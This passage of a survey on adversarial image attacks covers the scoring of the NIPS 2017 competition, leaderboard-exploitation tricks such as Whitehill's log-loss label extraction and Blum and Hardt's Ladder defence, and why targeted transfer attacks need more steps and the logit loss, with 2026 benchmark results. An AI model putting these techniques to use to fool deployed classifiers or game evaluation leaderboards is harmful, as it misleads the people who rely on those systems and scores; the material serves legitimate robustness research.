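Akiba says the participant's analysis that moved iwiwi's 2017 non-targeted attack from fourth place to first was of this PageRank type. He gives no formula, so it may differ from the version above. Readers cannot repeat the analysis from the competition report, because Kurakin and colleagues give totals and worst scores for the leading entries but not the table of every attack against every defence.

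Akiba concludes that iwiwi's attack was especially effective against the top defences. This is plausible, because the attack finished only 6,648 points behind the winner. That is little more than an attack could win from one defence, so a modest change of weights could have closed the gap. The later test by Xie and colleagues is also consistent with this conclusion, since TSAIL's defence did much better once they left out the attacks by iwiwi and toshi-k, though their budget was much larger than that of 2017. However, iwiwi's attack had the lowest worst-opponent score of the top five, 13.5%, so at least one defence stopped it most of the time. Presumably that defence carried little weight in the analysis.

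### Letting a game set the weights

Balduzzi and his co-authors propose a method that ignores copies without relying on one column. They call it Nash averaging and treat the table as a game between two players. One chooses a mixture of defences, p, to make accuracy as high as possible. The other chooses a mixture of attacks, q, to make it as low as possible:

max(p) min(q) Σ(d) Σ(a) p(d) · q(a) · S(d, a)

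At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own mixture. A defence's rating is its average accuracy against the equilibrium mixture of attacks, and an attack's rating is likewise its success against the equilibrium mixture of defences. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. (Their paper speaks of agents and tasks, which here are defences and attacks.)

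For P and Q the answer is simple. The strong attack is better against both defences, so it gets all the weight, and the ratings are 10% and 55%, the same as the worst-opponent scores. The two methods part company when neither attack is always better:

| Defence | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| T | 80% | 20% |
| U | 40% | 60% |

The equilibrium gives each attack half of the weight, and both defences rate 50%. If three teams enter X, T's ordinary mean rises from 50% to 65% and U's falls from 50% to 45%. Nash averaging splits X's half of the weight equally among the three copies, so the ratings stay at 50%. The worst-opponent score puts U ahead, by 40% to 20%. The defender's equilibrium strategy is to use T for a random quarter of the pictures and U for the rest, which gives 50% against either attack, provided that the attacker cannot tell which defence will be used.

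Nash averaging also handles the near-copy in the earlier example of three programs. It gives the extra task no weight, so the first and third programs tie at 85.06 and the second scores 85.00 whether or not that task is included. A near-tie seems right for programs whose original averages were 86, 85 and 84.

Such ties are typical, because everything with weight in the equilibrium mixture gets the same rating. When Balduzzi and his co-authors applied the method to 20 players of 54 Atari video games, the human player tied with the best programs. They suggest that the programs had seemed superior because the collection was skewed towards games that suited them. The tie may well be informative, but it would be a problem for a contest that has to award a first prize.

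The method has other drawbacks. It assumes an opponent who has seen the whole table and wants to do as much harm as possible. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the ratings may depend on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that a method that ignores copies leaves no way to treat one task as more important than another. The second objection matters in practice. If 95% of the attackers a website meets use the weak attack, P is the better defence for that website, but a Nash rating of 10% hides this. The operator would do better to know the break-even point of 78% and judge which side of it the website is on.

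Nash ratings can also jump after a small change in the data. Suppose that defence V has an accuracy of 50% under attack X and 50.1% under attack Y, and defence W has 10% and 90%. X is the better attack against both, so it gets all the weight, and the ratings are 50% for V and 10% for W. Now lower V's accuracy under Y to 49.9%, a difference of ten pictures out of 5,000. The attacker now does best to mix X and Y about equally, and both defences rate 49.95%, which raises W's rating by about 40 points even though its own results have not changed. Balduzzi and his co-authors acknowledge such jumps. They also acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the weights depend on the entries in the data, so a weakness that no entrant exploited does not affect the ratings.

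Targeted attacks do not fit the method neatly, because their scores are not the exact opposite of the defences' scores. Other researchers have extended equilibrium ratings to games with more than two players and without strictly opposed interests. However, *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that earlier extensions do not guarantee that adding copies of an entrant leaves the ratings unchanged, and proposes a new rating to restore that property.

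### A gap of half a percentage point

TSAIL beat Huang by 0.48 percentage points on the non-targeted track, which settles the contest under its rules. But someone choosing an attack to test a new classifier wants to know which would do better against defences that did not take part, and for that purpose the 105 defences are only a sample.

The sample looks larger than it is. If all 525,000 results for each attack were independent, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its chance error, would be about 0.08 points, and the gap would be six times as large. But each picture occurs 105 times in those results and each defence 5,000 times. A defence that happens to resist one attack affects thousands of results at once. The variance of the gap is therefore closer to

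V(defences) / 105 + V(pictures) / 5,000 + V(rest) / 525,000

where V(defences) is the variance, from one defence to another, in TSAIL's lead over Huang, V(pictures) is the same for pictures, and V(rest) covers what remains. More pictures reduce the second and third terms but leave the first as it was.

The published scores set a minimum for that first term. Huang's attack was ahead by at least 20.5 points against the defence that best resisted TSAIL's. Even if TSAIL's lead had been the same against each of the other 104 defences, this one exception would make the standard error about 0.20 points, and the gap would be at most 2.4 times that. The real leads surely varied more. If they had a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error from the defences alone would be 0.49 points, about the same as the gap itself. If the shares of defences fooled by the two attacks typically differed by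 20 points on each picture, 5,000 pictures would contribute another 0.28 points.

Comparing the two attacks on the same pictures and defences is still much better than comparing two separate averages, since a hard picture lowers both scores without changing the difference. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use this kind of paired test on a Kaggle contest to predict photo quality. They compared the top submission on the public leaderboard with the next nine, using 8,400 test items not used for that leaderboard. Even in that contest, where there were no opponents to sample, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the first after correction for multiple comparisons.

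With the full table, one could estimate the uncertainty by a paired bootstrap, which imitates a repetition of the contest by drawing from the results at hand:

1. Draw 105 defences at random from the 105, putting each back after it is drawn, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 5,000 pictures in the same way.
3. Calculate both attacks' mean scores on exactly these defences and pictures, and record the difference.
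4. Repeat this several thousand times.

The middle 95% of the recorded differences gives a range for the gap, and the share of repetitions in which TSAIL leads measures how stable the order is. In the 2017 contest, pictures came in batches of 100 with a common perturbation budget, so it would be safer to draw whole batches. Defences built on the same published network also tend to fail together, so one should draw them as a family. If the 105 defences amounted to 20 families, the uncertainty would be considerably larger than the simple procedure gives.

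The bootstrap is less useful for worst-opponent scores, because about 37% of the draws would leave out the most damaging opponent, and none could include an opponent more damaging than those that entered. The bootstrap also cannot correct for who chose to enter, such as the many teams that relied on Inception networks.

### Learning from the leaderboard

Teams can also distort a ranking by submitting repeatedly. In an ordinary Kaggle contest, the organisers publish the test items without their labels, teams submit predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Every score reveals something about the hidden labels. A team that keeps each change that raises its score will gradually fit those particular test items, even if it doesn't intend to.

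Blum and Hardt show that an attacker can raise a leaderboard score without any classifier. If every label is 0 or 1, the attacker submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final list by majority vote among them. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. If the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels, a rough calculation gives the final list a score of about 61% after 1,000 random submissions, though it would still be right only half of the time on any other items.

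A more informative score reveals the hidden labels faster. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, attacked a cancer screening contest that reported log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct label. He chose the probabilities for six items at a time so that every possible combination of labels would produce a different score, then worked out the labels from the score. Repeating this gave him a perfect score and fourth place among 848 contestants in the first stage, without training a classifier for the task. He recommends ranking contestants only on items that the leaderboard has never scored.

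Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the leaderboard reveals. It compares each new submission with the team's best published error rate. If the new error rate is lower by more than a margin η, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old figure. With a margin of one percentage point and a best error rate of 20%, a submission with 19.4% errors still shows as 20%, and the team does not learn whether it was slightly better or worse. A submission with 18.7% shows as 19%. The published figure can improve only about 100 times, so even a team that submits many times learns little.

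Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test items, the error of the best published score is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

whereas with the usual leaderboard a determined attacker can make it grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions on 4,000 items multiplies the second expression by ten and raises the first by about 11%. They also describe a version in which nobody has to choose the margin. It requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, over the test items, of the difference between the new submission's errors and those of the previous best.

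Blum and Hardt tried this version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to the photograph contest. In the top ten, two entries changed places in the final ranking and three in the public one. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The usual leaderboard had produced little overfitting there, so the result is not evidence that the contest needed the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting was low because teams that only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

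The guarantee weakens if a team opens many accounts and pools what it learns. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require about ten times as many items. To address this, Blum and Hardt propose running one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team.

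The NIPS 2017 organisers dealt with the problem more simply, by running the trial rounds on the practice pictures and the final on secret ones, where a team gained nothing from having fitted its program to the practice pictures, deliberately or by accident. Secret pictures also kept attackers from preparing alterations in advance and defenders from storing the answers.

New test pictures did not stop entrants from fitting their attacks to particular opponents. An attack tuned to the published Inception ResNet v2 works on new pictures as well as on old ones.

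To guard against this, organisers would have to hold back opponents as well as pictures, for example by privately training some defences and using them only in the final. They would need a fair number of these defences. If we apply Blum and Hardt's margin of s/√n to opponents instead of test items, and an attack's improvement varies by 5 points between defences, the organisers of a leaderboard with five defences, like AIcrowd's in 2018, should disregard any improvement below 2.2 points. With 105 defences the margin is 0.49 points, which is still slightly more than the gap between TSAIL and Huang.

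## Why targeted attacks need their own tests

Some of the 2017 teams ran their own tests, in which they built an attack using several networks and then tried the altered pictures on those networks and on others they had left out. Non-targeted attacks worked well on the networks left out, but targeted attacks almost never produced the chosen label there. Researchers took some years to find out how much of this failure came from the task itself and how much from the attacks.

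### Held-out networks in 2017

Sangxia Huang, who came second on both attack tracks, tested his non-targeted attack on 18,000 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3 labels correctly. The budget was 16. He used seven surrogates, two of them hardened, and held out three networks. Kurakin and colleagues include his results in their report:

| Network | Role | Pictures mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | surrogate | 96.7% |
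| Inception ResNet v2, hardened | surrogate | 87.4% |
| Inception v3, hardened | surrogate | 83.7% |
| Inception v4 | held out | 91.7% |
| Inception v3, hardened with more networks (first version) | held out | 62.8% |
| Inception v3, hardened with more networks (second version) | held out | 58.1% |

The attack's success rate barely dropped on the unseen undefended network, and the attack fooled each of the two unseen hardened networks more than half the time. These figures slightly overstate how well the attack works on unknown classifiers, because they include any mistakes the held-out networks would have made without an attack, and because all three networks belong to the Inception family, like most of the surrogates.

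Huang gives no such table for his targeted attack. He concludes only that it "does not transfer well and is not robust".

FatFingers, which placed third on the targeted track, measured both outcomes. Using 1,000 pictures, the team built targeted examples on one network at a time, with ten steps each, and tried them on many others. The examples generally produced the chosen label on the network they were built on, even if it was hardened. On the others they lowered accuracy, but the hit rate (the share of pictures that received the chosen label) was close to zero. Either measure alone would have been misleading about whether the attacks transferred.

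### One condition or 999

If zⱼ is the score that an unseen network gives to label j, the two kinds of success are:

Non-targeted: zⱼ > z_y for at least one label j other than the true label y

Targeted: z_t > zⱼ for every label j other than the target label t

With 1,000 labels, a non-targeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong labels outscores the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target label outscores all 999 others. Suppose an unseen network scores a picture as dog 8, cat 6 and truck 2, and an attack aimed at "truck" lowers the dog score by 3 and raises the truck score by 3. The scores are now dog 5, cat 6 and truck 5, so the network classifies the picture as "cat" and the attack misses its target, even though it moved both scores in the right direction.

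Liu and colleagues found that different networks stop giving the correct label at similar distances from a picture, and they also recorded which wrong labels came next. They moved a picture of an anemone fish in the direction of VGG-16's gradient and in a random direction at right angles to it. Each of the five networks gave between 9 and 21 different labels in the resulting plane, so for each network at least 979 of the 1,000 possible targets did not occur there. This helps explain why a single gradient step of any size usually misses a chosen label, even on the surrogate itself. The three ResNets all gave "orange" as their first wrong label, but farther out even their labels differed.

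A second plane followed the direction of a targeted attack on four of the networks. The regions where these four gave the target label overlapped well. The fifth network, which was not used in the attack, had a region for that label with nearly the same centre, but it was much smaller. A targeted attack therefore needs the target region to be in the same spot for the surrogate and the unseen network, whereas an untargeted attack can leave the correct region in many directions. These plots show a single picture, but they fit the very low hit rates that Liu and colleagues measured on 100 pictures with one surrogate.

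The regions may overlap because different networks learn some of the same meaningful features of each category, as Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) suggest in *On Success and Simplicity*. When they let targeted perturbations grow without limit, the results began to resemble the target category. For each of the 1,000 possible targets, they also attacked a uniform grey picture at a budget of 16 and added the resulting perturbation, unchanged, to 1,000 photographs. On average, this produced the target label 65.9% of the time on VGG-16, but only 4.7% of the time on Inception v3. On their account, a targeted attack has to produce some of the target's meaningful features to transfer, while a non-targeted attack can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to a person.

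### Averaging over surrogates

The difference also affects how an attacker should combine surrogates. FatFingers compared two ways. In both, pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, and M is the number of surrogates:

Average of probabilities: −log( (p₁ + … + p_M) / M )

Average of losses: −(log p₁ + … + log p_M) / M

For the same number of steps, the team's targeted attacks did better with the average of losses. The team attributes this to the average being easier to optimise, because it treats each network separately. In the gradient of the first formula, surrogate i has weight pᵢ / (p₁ + … + p_M), its share of the total probability that the surrogates give the target. If one surrogate already gives the target a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.0001, the second has about one ten-thousandth of the weight, so the network that the attack has yet to fool barely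 affects the gradient. The second formula gives each of the two surrogates half the weight.

The same arithmetic is useful in a non-targeted attack, where pᵢ is the probability of the true label, because the first formula gives most weight to the surrogates that still label the picture correctly. This may be why Dong and colleagues, whose test was non-targeted, found that averaging probabilities worked slightly better than averaging losses. A rule for combining surrogates that suits one kind of attack can be a poor choice for the other.

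### Attacks that stopped too early

Zhao and colleagues argue that the main fault of early targeted attacks was stopping too soon. Most targeted attacks at the time took 20 steps or fewer, and TSAIL's 2017 targeted entry took at most 40. A non-targeted attack reaches nearly its best transfer within a few steps, so researchers had used the same small number for targeted attacks, which need far more.

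To test this, they used the 1,000 practice pictures from the 2017 competition and the target labels supplied with them. They kept the limit on the total change to any pixel value at 16 and ran up to 300 steps, each changing a value by at most 2. Eight steps can reach that limit, so the attack uses nearly all its steps to rearrange the perturbation within it. They combined momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing of the picture before each gradient calculation.

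They also compared losses. Cross-entropy is the name of the usual loss, here calculated for the target label. The logit loss is simply the target label's raw score with a minus sign, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The table gives the hit rates on unseen networks after 20, 100 and 300 steps:

| Surrogate → unseen network | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6% | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5% |
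| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4% | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1% | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6% | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2% |
| VGG-16 → Inception v3 | 0 / 0.1 / 0% | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.9% |

After 20 steps on ResNet-50, the two losses are only 2.4 points apart on DenseNet-121, but after 300 they are 29.9 points apart. Early stopping therefore made targeted attacks look weak and hid which one was better. It can even reverse the ranking of two losses. In a test with several surrogates, a third loss, Po+Trip, led cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

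The experiment only partly refutes the early pessimism. With a single surrogate, a hit rate of 72.5% was unheard of in 2017, but 0.9% is not much better than what the teams saw then.

It also puts one of Huang's findings in a different light. His non-targeted attack stretched and tilted each picture slightly at random and averaged the resulting gradients, which he used to improve transfer. In his targeted attack the same trick severely reduced the hit rate, even on the surrogates, and usually produced some other wrong label, so he left it out. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite: random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. The number of steps probably accounts for most of the disagreement. Random changes make each gradient a noisier guide to one particular label, and it takes many steps for the noise to average out.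 The 2018 tests by Sharma and colleagues, in which random resizing paid off only with a thousand steps, point the same way. (Huang's transformations were also of a different kind, which may have played a part.)

### Why the loss matters

Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of the logit loss by the size of the gradient. With respect to the target label's score z_t, the gradients are

cross-entropy: p_t − 1

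logit loss: −1

where p_t is the target label's probability on the surrogate. When p_t reaches 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is down to −0.01, and at 0.9999 it is −0.0001. The logit loss keeps pushing with the same force, so more steps continue to help.

This can only be part of the explanation, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient component and takes steps of the same size however small the gradient is. The two losses also have gradients that point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target's score and lowers the scores of other labels, mostly those that still score highest on the surrogate. Other labels may score highest on an unseen network, which makes lowering the surrogate's top labels less useful. The logit loss only raises the target's score. Zhao and colleagues also tried a well-known loss that compares the target's score with the highest score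 among the other labels, and it did consistently worse than the logit loss. The difference in direction could explain this result, although such a loss can also stop changing once the target leads by a set margin.

### Easy and hard target labels

The same attack can look strong or weak depending on who picks the labels. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by hand so that each was far in meaning from the true label. Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely label, and Dong and colleagues used random ones. Zhao and colleagues measured how much this matters by ranking all 1,000 labels by their probability for the unaltered picture and aiming at different ranks:

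| Rank of the target label | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

The hit rate of cross-entropy falls by nearly three quarters from the easiest target to the hardest, while that of the logit loss falls by little more than a third. Cross-entropy is the best of the three losses for the second-ranked label and the worst for every other rank in the table. A researcher who tested only the most likely wrong label would therefore choose cross-entropy, which is the wrong loss for nearly every other target.

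A label drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones has an average rank of 501, so random targets should give results near the middle of the table and are a sensible default. But someone worried about an attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit sign needs results for that pair of labels, which may rank close together. The least likely label is the better test for harder cases.

The number of possible outputs probably matters as well. On CIFAR-10, a target is one of ten labels. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) covers attacks that make a speech recognition system transcribe a chosen sentence, and with a vocabulary of 170,000 words, a five-word sentence is one of about 10²⁶. The paper's hypothesis is that the more precisely an attacker specifies the output, the less often the attack transfers, even when it still succeeds on the surrogate. Speech systems differ from image classifiers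 in many other ways, so a fair test would vary the precision within one task, as the paper proposes. In any case, a hit rate on CIFAR-10 is no guide to the hit rate on ImageNet, where the chance rate is about a hundred times lower.

### Similar and dissimilar networks

Zhao and colleagues show how testing on easy networks can hide differences between attacks. They took six networks from two families, Inception and ResNet, and held out each in turn while using the other five as surrogates, so every held-out network had close relatives among the surrogates. After 100 steps, the three losses had average success rates between 84.4% and 88.1%, too close to rank them with much confidence. When the held-out network had no relatives among the surrogates, the logit loss did far better than the other two.

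Resemblance between networks can't be the whole explanation, because it would help equally in both directions. With the logit loss, examples built on ResNet-50 hit their target on VGG-16 62.7% of the time, but examples built on VGG-16 hit theirs on ResNet-50 only 11.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues think the shortcuts between layers in ResNet and DenseNet make these networks better surrogates. They tentatively attribute the low hit rates on Inception v3 to its elaborate design, with filters of several sizes and two auxiliary classifiers, and leave the question to later work.

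Whether an improvement to an attack helps more on easy or hard pairs can also depend on how the gain is measured. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes finished adversarial examples and tests this with random targets. Fine-tuning raised the hit rate of a cross-entropy attack from 44.9% to 66.3% on the pair ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and from 3.9% to 13.6% on the harder pair ResNet-50 to Inception v3. The paper concludes that harder pairs benefit more, which is true of the ratio (3.5 against 1.5) but not of the gain in percentage points (9.7 against 21.4).

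The budget can also change which of two attacks does better. Zhao and colleagues compared their logit attack with TTP, which trains a separate generator network for each target label. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the unseen network, TTP succeeded more often at a budget of 16 (79.6% against 75.9%) but less often at a budget of 8 (37.5% against 44.5%). They suspect that TTP relies on drawing clear features of the target category, so a smaller budget hurts it more.

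The success of attacks on models that answer in words depends on the budget at least as much. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports tests on 100 pictures with M-Attack, an existing method that sends no queries to the final model. M-Attack's best result on any of the paper's measures rose from 21% at a budget of 4 to 63% at 8 and 96% at 16. Because there is no fixed list of labels, these measures score how well the model's answer matches the content of the target, so they are not comparable with hit rates on ImageNet.

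### Targeted attacks in 2026

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives targeted attacks 300 steps and non-targeted attacks ten steps. It uses the 2017 practice pictures, a budget of 16 and, in most tests, an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows hit rates for the logit loss and three newer methods: CFM, Everywhere and L2T. CFM randomly mixes the network's internal features for the attacked picture with those of clean pictures. Everywhere spreads the attack over many small regions of the picture. L2T, designed for non-targeted attacks, transforms the picture before each gradient calculation.

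| Unseen classifier | Logit loss | CFM | Everywhere | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 22.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| Inception v3 | 19.4% | 46.9% | 44.5% | 79.4% |
| ViT | 2.4% | 21.6% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| Swin | 10.5% | 46.0% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| TSAIL's type of denoiser | 32.6% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 86.8% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
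| DiffPure | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 2.9% |

ViT and Swin are transformers, built quite differently from the surrogate. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. DiffPure cleans the picture with an image generator before classifying it.

Targeted transfer between undefended networks is no longer rare, even with one surrogate. Inception v3 had resisted every single-surrogate attack by Zhao and colleagues, but under L2T it gave the attacker's chosen label for four in five pictures. The kind of denoiser that won the defence track in 2017 offered no visible protection against L2T. The last three defences in the table blocked it almost completely, but because the surrogate was undefended, this is weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who uses hardened surrogates.

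Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for targets generally beat those designed without them. L2T is an exception, because it matched or beat Everywhere, the best purpose-built method of its kind, on every unseen classifier in the benchmark.

Simpler methods still succeed far less often at targeted attacks than at non-targeted ones. A plain non-targeted attack on four surrogates made the benchmark's four unseen transformers misclassify 32% to 68% of the pictures. The targeted version, apparently with the same surrogates, produced the target label on at most 0.9%.

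Even two tests with nearly the same description can give different results. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same pictures, the same budget and 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues hit the target on VGG-16 62.7% of the time, while Wang and colleagues hit it 22.8% of the time and reached only 57.2% on the surrogate. The surrogates may have differed, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer versions of ResNet-50, which are trained on more varied pictures and are harder to attack. The two groups may also have combined the loss with different techniques.

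### What to report

Readers first need the hit rate, the share of attacks that produce the target label, reported under that name. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives only one formula for success, which counts any wrong label. Most of its targeted results must still be hit rates, because they are so close to zero on the adversarially trained network. The same table lists 45.2% for the OPS attack on that network, where no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%, so the OPS figure looks like an error rate. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports mean success of 87.06% for targeted attacks and 87.07% for non-targeted ones. These rates usually differ widely, so both figures probably count any error.

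Some researchers count a hit when the target is among the five most probable labels, rather than requiring it to be the most probable. In the single-surrogate tests by Liu and colleagues, the highest hit rate on an unseen network was 4% under the strict rule and 10% under the looser one. The looser rule can also count pictures whose target was already in the top five before the attack. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) therefore reports a second rate that excludes these pictures, which is the right correction for any test with easy targets.

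The plain error rate should be reported with the hit rate, because a defence has failed whenever its label is wrong. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports both, and adds two transfer rates that count only the examples that succeeded on the surrogate. These are useful for studying transfer but can mislead about an attack's strength. Suppose an attack on 1,000 pictures hits the target on the surrogate 500 times, and 100 of those examples also hit it on the unseen network. The targeted transfer rate is 20% and the hit rate is 10%. With more steps, the attack hits the target on the surrogate all 1,000 times and on the unseen network 150 times. The transfer rate falls to 15%, although the attack now succeeds on 50% more pictures.

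Average transfer rates also hide large differences between pictures. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how often each starting picture's adversarial examples would transfer. For targeted attacks, the mean was 2%, and no picture's rate exceeded 60%. An attacker who needs a particular picture to produce a particular label has much less reason for confidence than an average over many pictures may suggest.

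Evaluators should describe how they choose targets exactly enough for others to repeat it. Random targets should be drawn from all wrong labels, and the list should be published. If the target is the least likely label, evaluators should name the network that ranked the labels. They should also report the hit rate at several step counts, as Zhao and colleagues did with 20, 100 and 300 steps, because if the rate is still rising when the attack stops, the result depends on the step limit as much as on the attack.

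## Standardised comparisons of transfer attacks

People who propose an attack usually choose their own surrogates, number of steps, test networks and competing attacks. Each choice changes the success rate, so figures from different papers are poor evidence of which attack is better. A benchmark instead runs many published attacks under the same conditions. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) covers more than 30 transfer attacks, and *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten. Wang and colleagues published by far the largest benchmark in February 2026, as part of a review of more than a hundred attacks.

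### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues sort attacks into six categories by what they change in the basic iterated attack. They ran most of the non-targeted attacks for ten steps and the targeted ones for 300, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16 in both cases. They tested the resulting non-targeted images on 13 classifiers: four convolutional networks (including the surrogate), four transformers and five defences. Convolutional networks pass small filters over the picture, while transformers cut it into patches and relate each patch to the others.

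The table lists the attack with the highest average in each category and the share of pictures that three unseen classifiers mislabelled:

| Category | What the attacks change | Best attack | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | – | – | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Gradient-based | how each step uses the gradients | MEF | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
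| Input transformation | the picture from which the surrogate's gradient comes | OPS | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| Objective function | the loss | BFA | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |
| Model-related | the surrogate itself | DRA | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| Ensemble-based | the number of surrogates or how the attack combines them | MBA | 53.7% | 82.1% | 48.6% |
| Generation-based | a trained network produces the perturbation | LTP | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% |

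The improvement on transformers is large. OPS fooled ViT 90.6% of the time, twelve times the plain iterated attack's 7.5%, with the same surrogate, budget, steps and pictures. OPS calculates its gradients on randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the picture. ViT's ordinary errors can explain little of the OPS score, because the plain attack's 7.5% includes them too. On the adversarially trained network, where ordinary errors probably account for most of the plain attack's score, MEF adds only about 8 points to that score and DRA about 31.

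The benchmark's averages can overstate how well attacks transfer, because they include the networks attacked directly. Excluding the surrogate hardly changes the average for OPS, which falls from 91.2% to 90.4%, but it matters more for weak attacks. The single-step attack leads the plain iterated attack by 30.3% to 27.7% over all 13 classifiers, but by 28.7% to 21.7% over the 12 unseen ones. The average is most misleading for a targeted attack that simply combines several surrogates. Its average is 26.2% over all the classifiers, but 0.3% over the nine unseen ones if its surrogates were the same four as in the non-targeted tests, as the individual scores suggest.

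### How comparisons become unfair

Wang and colleagues complain most about missing baselines. ATTA, LPM and MaskBlock, which transform the image before each gradient calculation, average 40.2%, 39.7% and 41.8%. The momentum attack they build on averages 38.3%, so a paper that compared them only with that attack could report progress. But DIM, the first attack in their category, averages 49.6% using only random resizing and padding. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an attack with others in its category, and testing separately how well it combines with attacks from other categories.

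Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of gradient-based attacks, noting that several newer ones do worse than VMI. In their table, ten of the 21 attacks listed after VMI have a lower average success rate than its 52.7%. The criticism is not entirely fair, because VMI uses more computation per step, correcting each gradient with the gradients at random points nearby. With 20 such points per step, as in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ten steps take 210 gradient calculations. AI-FGTM, one of the newer attacks that VMI beats, needs only ten for the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, but their own results tables give only success rates.

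Giving attacks unequal numbers of steps can reverse their ranking. *RobustBlack* reports tests on an undefended ResNet-50 in which the momentum attack succeeded 88.8% of the time and an attack that smooths its gradients succeeded 83.5% of the time, each with its standard number of steps. With twice as many steps, the momentum attack reached 91.6% and the smoothing attack 89.3%. Doubling the steps for the smoothing attack alone would therefore have ranked it above the momentum attack.

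The number of surrogates matters even more. Yang and colleagues ran the momentum attack at a budget of 16 against eight unseen classifiers, four of them defences. Its average success rate was 72.6% with four surrogates and 93.2% with 20. SVRE, a more elaborate way of combining four surrogates, reached 79.8%. A comparison that gave a new combination method 20 surrogates and its rivals four would therefore mostly measure the effect of the extra surrogates. Yang and colleagues propose drawing four surrogates at random from the 20 at every step, which gives 88.4%. This takes no more computation than using the same four throughout, but it requires access to all 20, so whether the comparison is fair depends on whether the attacker is short of computation or of surrogates.

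The 2026 benchmark may contain such a mismatch itself. Its ensemble table lists the same four surrogates for every attack: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3. One attack, Ghost, makes random variants of a surrogate by switching off some of its units and altering its shortcuts. It fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but VGG-16 only 77.4% and Inception v3 51.6%, and the two lower rates look like scores on unseen networks. Wang and colleagues attribute Ghost's low average to a lack of diversity among its variants, but more likely the table compares variants of one network with four separate networks. The momentum attack with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate is a better comparison, and Ghost beats it 39.2% to 33.1% over the 12 other classifiers.

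Another fault, which Wang and colleagues do not list, is tuning an attack on the networks used to test it. In their results, adding gradient smoothing to the momentum attack lowers its success on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0% but raises it on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. Over the 12 unseen classifiers, the attack averages 33.1% without smoothing and 33.9% with it. If a researcher kept the better setting for each classifier, the average would rise to 36.1%, but an attacker facing an unknown classifier could not make that choice. Researchers can avoid this fault by choosing all settings on one group of networks and reporting results on another.

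Some researchers test adversarial examples before saving them as ordinary image files. An attack may change a colour value from 120 to 120.4, but the file stores whole numbers, so the change is lost. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every example before testing it.

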